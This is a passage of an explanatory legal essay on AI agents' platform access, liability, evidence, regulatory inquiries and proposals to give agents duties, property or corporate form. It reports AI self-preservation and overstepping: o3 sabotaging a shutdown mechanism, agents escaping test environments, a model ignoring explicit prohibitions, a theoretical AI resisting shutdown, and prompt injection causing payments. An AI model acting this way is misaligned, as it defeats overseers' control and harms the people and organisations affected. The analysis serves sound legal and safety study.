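Pattison and colleagues argue that a customer who may use a service should be able to use it through an agent, because the agent claims no new right when it acts on the customer's behalf. They see an agent as another way to browse, and think a website shouldn't turn people away for using the wrong browser.

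They attach conditions that require the agent to identify itself and show that somebody authorized it. The platform must disclose what it blocks and why, and any restriction must address a concrete risk in the least restrictive way that works. The platform could limit agents because of server load, fraud, safety or other people's privacy, but not to protect its own agent from competition.

Amazon replies that a business may choose its intermediaries. It compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Constantin reports more specific complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, scrapes account data and bypasses personalised recommendations. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Platforms also told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request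 may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor. Agents also don't look at ads, though Pattison and colleagues reply that the law already lets people block ads.

The comparison with a browser is weaker than Pattison and colleagues suggest. They argue that an AI agent, unlike a friend who borrows a password, gains nothing for itself. That is true of the software, but the company behind it earns subscription revenue and, in Comet's case, receives screenshots of the customer's account. A platform has reason to ask where the screenshots go. But Amazon gains from excluding rivals, because it launched its own AI agents in 2025, and the Ninth Circuit found its evidence of harm weak. An unlimited right to refuse agents would let any large platform decide which ones its customers can use.

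Both sides want agents to identify themselves, but this won't happen easily without a rule. Amazon objected that Comet's browser label didn't show when a user had switched on the assistant, but a label that did would have let Amazon block the assistant at once. Developers have little reason to label their agents if the label only gets them blocked, while platforms are reluctant to admit agents they can't recognise. A rule that requires identification therefore needs to give agents that comply some right of access. Pattison and colleagues suggest legislation on common credentials and disclosure, and Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on agent access in June 2026. Until such legislation passes, a company whose agent uses supplier websites should read those sites' terms.

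### Design choices as evidence

A deployer's security design can help or hurt the deployer in court. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link between an AI's action and the person behind it "thin identity", and argue that the law can't hold that person to account without it. Giving an agent its own identity provides this link. If the agent makes a payment, the link can clear a clerk of having made it and help the deployer show a court which agent was involved. It also makes it hard for the deployer to claim that the payment came from somewhere else.

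A narrow task grant is good evidence of care. If the agent could pay only approved bills, for example, the company took the kind of precaution that Hand's test favours. A grant that existed only as a sentence in the prompt may be worse than none, because it would show that the company recognised the risk and relied on the model to follow the instruction.

Logs can show that an outside email caused the payment, which the company needs to prove if its provider promised protection against injection. The same logs could also be used against the company, since they may show 200 approvals at two seconds each or an alert that nobody opened. Keeping fewer records to avoid this risk is usually a mistake. Without them, the company can't prove its claim against the provider, and US courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic evidence once it expects a lawsuit. The presumption in the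 EU directive gives manufacturers a similar reason to keep records they can disclose.

Plaintiffs also use companies' advertising as evidence against them. Mobley's complaint quoted Workday's promise on its website to move candidates forward or reject them automatically. Amazon used Perplexity's description of an assistant that behaves like "an efficient human shopper" to argue that Perplexity was responsible for what the assistant did. In court, Perplexity described the same assistant as mere software with no intent. A company that sells its agent as an autonomous worker should expect opponents to quote that description in court, and one that calls its agent a simple tool may have to explain why the company itself chose the tool's next step.

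### The 2026 inquiries

Regulators can act even when no customer sues. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The FTC has demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Axios reported in late October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

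The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither standard depends on whether the agent was hijacked. A provider that promised a secure test environment or a safe product could be liable whether an intruder or its own model caused the failure. But the incidents in which agents left their test environments mostly harmed outside organisations, so the FTC may have to explain how consumers were affected.

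Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, including tests on unreleased models. The Commission would then have to show that these tests fall outside the exemption, or rely on what the companies did with models already on the market.

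The payments office won't recover its $40,000 through either inquiry, because fines under the AI Act go to public funds and private companies can't sue under the FTC's statute. An inquiry can still help the office indirectly. Its published findings may show what a provider knew about a weakness and when, and negligence claims often depend on that.

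## Whether the agent itself can be held to account

When the invoice agent makes a bad payment, a court can question the company, judge it and order it to pay, but nobody asks the agent itself to answer for the payment. Several legal scholars want to change this by giving AI agents legal duties, property of their own or a company to run. Whether that would work depends partly on what accountability requires beyond a traceable identity.

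### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about European officials rather than software, defines accountability narrowly enough to test. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, an auditor or a court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

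The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An audit office, for instance, can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. But some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency isn't enough either, because even if a company published every log its agent produced, no one would be accountable unless a forum examined them.

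| Element | Accounts clerk | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Obligation to answer** | The clerk owes the auditors an answer | The company owes them an answer, and the agent is part of the evidence |
| **Explanation** | The clerk remembers the payment, but may lie about it | The agent writes an explanation on request, perhaps with no memory of the payment |
| **Questions** | Auditors can interview the clerk for a few hours | Auditors can ask thousands of questions and replay the payment |
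| **Judgement** | Auditors compare the clerk's conduct with company rules | Auditors compare the agent's conduct with the task grant |
| **Consequences** | The clerk may lose pay, a job or a reputation | The company can cut the agent's permissions, retrain it or delete it |

The agent is easier to question than the clerk, but investigators have to decide which copy to ask. If the copy that made the payment has shut down, a new one can only interpret the log, as an outsider would. The experiments on models' explanations suggest that even the original copy might not give the real cause. A justification is easier to check than an explanation. If the agent answers that the grant covered bills up to $1,200 and this one was $1,180, an auditor can confirm both figures, regardless of why the agent paid.

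Consequences are the hardest element to apply. Suppose the company runs a thousand copies of the agent and deletes the one that made a bad payment. The other 999 keep running with the same flaw. If the company resets that copy instead, the copy won't remember what happened. Retraining can change what all the copies do, but like a repair, it comes after the damage, whereas a clerk who might lose a job has a reason to be careful before the money goes out.

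Arbel and colleagues think the prospect of a loss can influence an agent too. Agents already adjust their plans to drawbacks and obstacles, and a legal penalty is one more drawback. An agent doesn't need to feel fear or anything else to respond this way, since even bacteria change course in response to nutrients and toxins. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown of "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said the computer held their only copy.

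This is some evidence that what an agent stands to lose affects its behaviour, but the effect depended on a few words in a prompt, which makes it a weak basis for deterrence. The model also responded to the threat by disabling the mechanism, and an agent facing a fine might likewise try to avoid detection. And a penalty won't deter a hijacked agent that believes it is paying a genuine bill.

Investigators can learn a lot by questioning the invoice agent, but any financial consequence falls on the company, so the agent isn't accountable in Bovens's sense.

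### Identity, duties and liability

People often confuse three claims about AI agents. The first is that an agent should have an identity, so that others can tell which agent acted. The second is that it should have duties, meaning rules the agent itself can break. The third is that it should bear liability, so that it pays from its own assets for the harm it does.

Giving an agent an identity doesn't give it duties or liability. A delivery van has a number plate, but the van has no duty to obey the speed limit and doesn't pay the fine. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves, but treat them only as a means for users to exercise their own rights. The agent identities that Microsoft and Google sell work the same way.

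The law can also separate duties from liability. It could give an agent duties and make a company pay whenever the agent broke them. Maritime law allows liability without duties: a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage, although nobody thinks the ship broke a rule.

Duties and liability both depend on identity, because a court can't judge an agent's conduct or collect money from it without knowing which agent it is. So giving agents identities makes it possible to give them duties or liability, but it isn't a reason to do so.

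### Duties without rights

The proposals differ in what they would do for someone the agent has harmed. Suppose the invoice agent, which nobody has hijacked, wrongly flags a self-employed printer for billing the company twice for one job and emails a warning to other businesses in the company's address book. The printer loses $40,000 in orders. Under existing law, the printer would probably have to show that somebody at the company was careless.

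*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents that refuse to break the law, even when the people they serve tell them to. Its main concern is government, where an agent might carry out an unlawful order that a human official would refuse. An agent can't break a law that doesn't apply to it, so the paper proposes making agents "legal actors". The law would impose duties on agents and treat their actions as their own, without giving them rights.

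They see no contradiction in this, because children have rights but fewer duties than adults, so the reverse should be possible too. They acknowledge that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, and reject it as a model. They answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by saying that we don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect a murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to.

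*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds that the law already has actors without full personhood, including some Spanish entities, but questions whether developers can make agents obey the law reliably. That doubt is reasonable, since even an explicit prohibition didn't always stop Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's replays.

A simpler approach is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, accepts that this test would be easier to introduce, but expects it to stop working as agents do things that no human can, such as holding hundreds of conversations at once or erasing their own memories. The test also fails for any law written only for AI agents. And under the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, the employee must have broken a duty, so a similar rule for agents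 needs a duty that the agent can break.

That last point could help the printer. If the agent had a duty not to spread false accusations, its email would count as a wrong, and an employer-style rule could make the company pay the full $40,000 even if everyone there had been careful. However, a legislature could get the same result by making companies strictly liable for harm their agents cause, without placing any duty on the agent. The agent's duty would give courts a standard for judging its conduct, but the agent itself would pay nothing.

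O'Keefe and colleagues want other measures besides lawsuits, because victims may struggle to detect an agent's wrongdoing or prove that it caused their loss. They suggest testing agents before governments deploy them in sensitive roles and letting people cancel bad contracts that a lawless agent induced them to sign.

### A company for agents to run

To hold an agent accountable, the law has to determine where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will restrain Betty. If the twins don't mind which of them gets what she wants, punishing one leaves the other free to continue for both, so the law has to treat them as a single agent.

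The law would have to make the same judgement about software by working out which pieces share goals. Arbel and colleagues call this "thick identity", in contrast to the "thin" link between an action and a human. Thick identity is hard to establish for an agent that runs as seventeen copies, calls on models from three companies and replaces its own model partway through. Most of those pieces may have stopped running before anyone investigates.

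Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own but AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and the law would require it to disclose its owners. An AI manager would hold the company's cryptographic key and could issue tokens that give other AIs narrower powers. Anything an AI did with the key or a valid token would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp couldn't argue that an agent had exceeded its instructions. A public registry would let a bank check a signature and a spending limit in a fraction of a second.

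This settles by legal rule which agent acted, so the law no longer has to count copies. Arbel and colleagues expect self-interest to make the A-corp's goals coherent. Every AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so a manager will share broad powers only with software that has the same goals, and A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. They report no trial of this, and they acknowledge that the human owners could disrupt it by taking the money out as dividends. An A-corp that fails may also leave its victims unpaid, so outsiders would bear part of the cost of eliminating A-corps that choose badly.

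Suppose the company had put its invoice agent in an A-corp with $15,000. The printer wouldn't have to prove which copy wrote the email, because the signature would identify the A-corp. But Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they invested. The printer could collect $15,000 and might never recover the other $25,000. A court could make the owner pay the rest if the owner had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its funds with the owner's or used it for fraud.

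People may be able to give an AI agent something similar to legal personhood without a new law. Bayern points out in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) that an agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output. A company's founding agreement could therefore require the company to do whatever a program decides, which would give the program many of the practical powers of a legal person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting personhood to AI, but those laws may not apply to an ordinary company that follows a program's decisions.

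### Property and contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) examines conflict between people and future AIs that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An AI company will want to switch off or reprogram any AI whose goals only partly match the company's, which gives the AI a reason to resist. In the paper's game-theoretic model, each side's best move is to disable the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects the company to switch it off.

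They would therefore let these AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. Trade would then make peace worth more to both sides than conflict. They reject a bare right not to be switched off, partly because people couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs became more capable.

Property also matters for ordinary deterrence, because an agent can't lose money it doesn't have. If *p* is the chance that the law catches an offender, *F* is the fine and *A* is the agent's assets, the agent's expected loss is:

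*p* × min(*F*, *A*)

Suppose an illegal shortcut is worth $500 to the agent, the fine is $2,000 and the authorities catch half of all offenders. An agent with $10,000 would lose $1,000 on average, so it should obey the law. An agent with $600 can lose only what it has, which averages to $300, so it gains by taking the shortcut. No fine can deter an agent with no assets.

If the agent had property rights, the printer would have something to collect but still no claim against the agent. The law would also have to give the agent a duty towards the printer, and Salib and Goldstein think such duties can be enforceable only after the agent has the basic rights. Their proposal also poorly suits an invoice agent that has no property or long-term plans, but it explains why a duty backed only by sanctions may achieve little.

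### Empty shells

In early 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In *Of, For, and By the People*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) opposed legal personhood for AI, concluding that the difficulty of holding an electronic person to account when it violates people's rights outweighs any moral benefit.

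The obvious risk is that a company will put its riskiest agent in a separate legal person with almost no money. Victims could sue that person and win but collect next to nothing. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Creditors of the International Tin Council faced this problem when it ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Governments had set up the council to stabilise the price of tin, but Britain's highest court held in 1989 that it was a separate legal person and that creditors couldn't claim from its member states.

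Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when they have underfunded a company, and that the law could remove limited liability if that proved necessary. A legislature could also require a minimum amount of capital or insurance, or keep the company that deploys the agent liable alongside it. The next table uses invented figures to compare these rules for an agent whose legal entity holds only $1,000 unless the law requires more. The last column assumes that the agent sends the same false warning about 1,000 suppliers, each of which loses $40,000.

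| Rule | One printer recovers | Each of 1,000 suppliers recovers |
|---|---|---|
| **No requirement** | $1,000 | $1 |
| **At least $25,000 in capital** | $25,000 | $25 |
| **Insurance for $100,000** | $40,000 | About $100 |
| **The deploying company, with $10 million, is also liable** | $40,000 | About $10,000 |

Capital and insurance rules designed for single accidents fail when copies of an agent repeat one mistake. But insurance has another advantage, because an insurer has good reason to act as a forum. It can ask for logs, question the design and raise the price after an accident. If the chance of a $40,000 claim is 5% a year, the expected cost is $2,000 a year. An extra check that cuts the chance to 1% lowers the expected cost to $400, which gives the company a financial reason to add it.

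In all these replies, the money comes from people or companies outside the agent, which weakens the case for making the agent liable. If the company stays fully liable, the agent's liability adds little more than a fund for victims, and compulsory insurance could provide one without a new legal person.

Arbel and colleagues answer that people can't monitor everything an agent does. If a Walmart employee murders people, the law punishes the employee, because Walmart often couldn't have prevented it. They think the law will need the same option for AI agents. But a company has much more control over an agent than over an employee. It can choose the model, remove the agent's access to email and test it a thousand times before giving it work. Making the company liable encourages it to take these precautions. The case for making the agent liable becomes stronger if agents start to hold assets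 and run for months without supervision, and if better evidence shows that they respond to legal penalties by obeying the law.

### Blame in the wrong place

Another worry is that people will blame the agent to avoid responsibility themselves. A manager who can say "the agent broke its duty" may get fewer questions about why the agent had access to the address book. O'Keefe and colleagues deny that their proposal would allow this. They would require developers and users to make sure their agents follow the law, and they suggest that courts might treat deploying a lawless agent as careless in itself. California's Assembly Bill 316 already limits such excuses. Any statute that gives agents duties should also state that the people who develop and use them keep their own duties.

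Keeping people liable creates the opposite danger, that the blame falls on whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver was partly to blame. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, and the investigators criticised its supervision of its drivers.

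In the payments office, the clerk who clicked "allow" would probably take the blame for the agent's mistake. Judging by Anthropic's test of approval prompts, a clerk who reviews 200 requests a day will miss most of the bad ones. An agent's sponsor in Microsoft's Entra, who has little control over the agent, could be blamed in a similar way.

Investigators should establish what each person could see and what each could have changed. A clerk who approved a new bank account despite a clear warning bears some responsibility. If the clerk saw only a line of code and was doing the two-hundredth review of the day, investigators should question the manager who designed the review.
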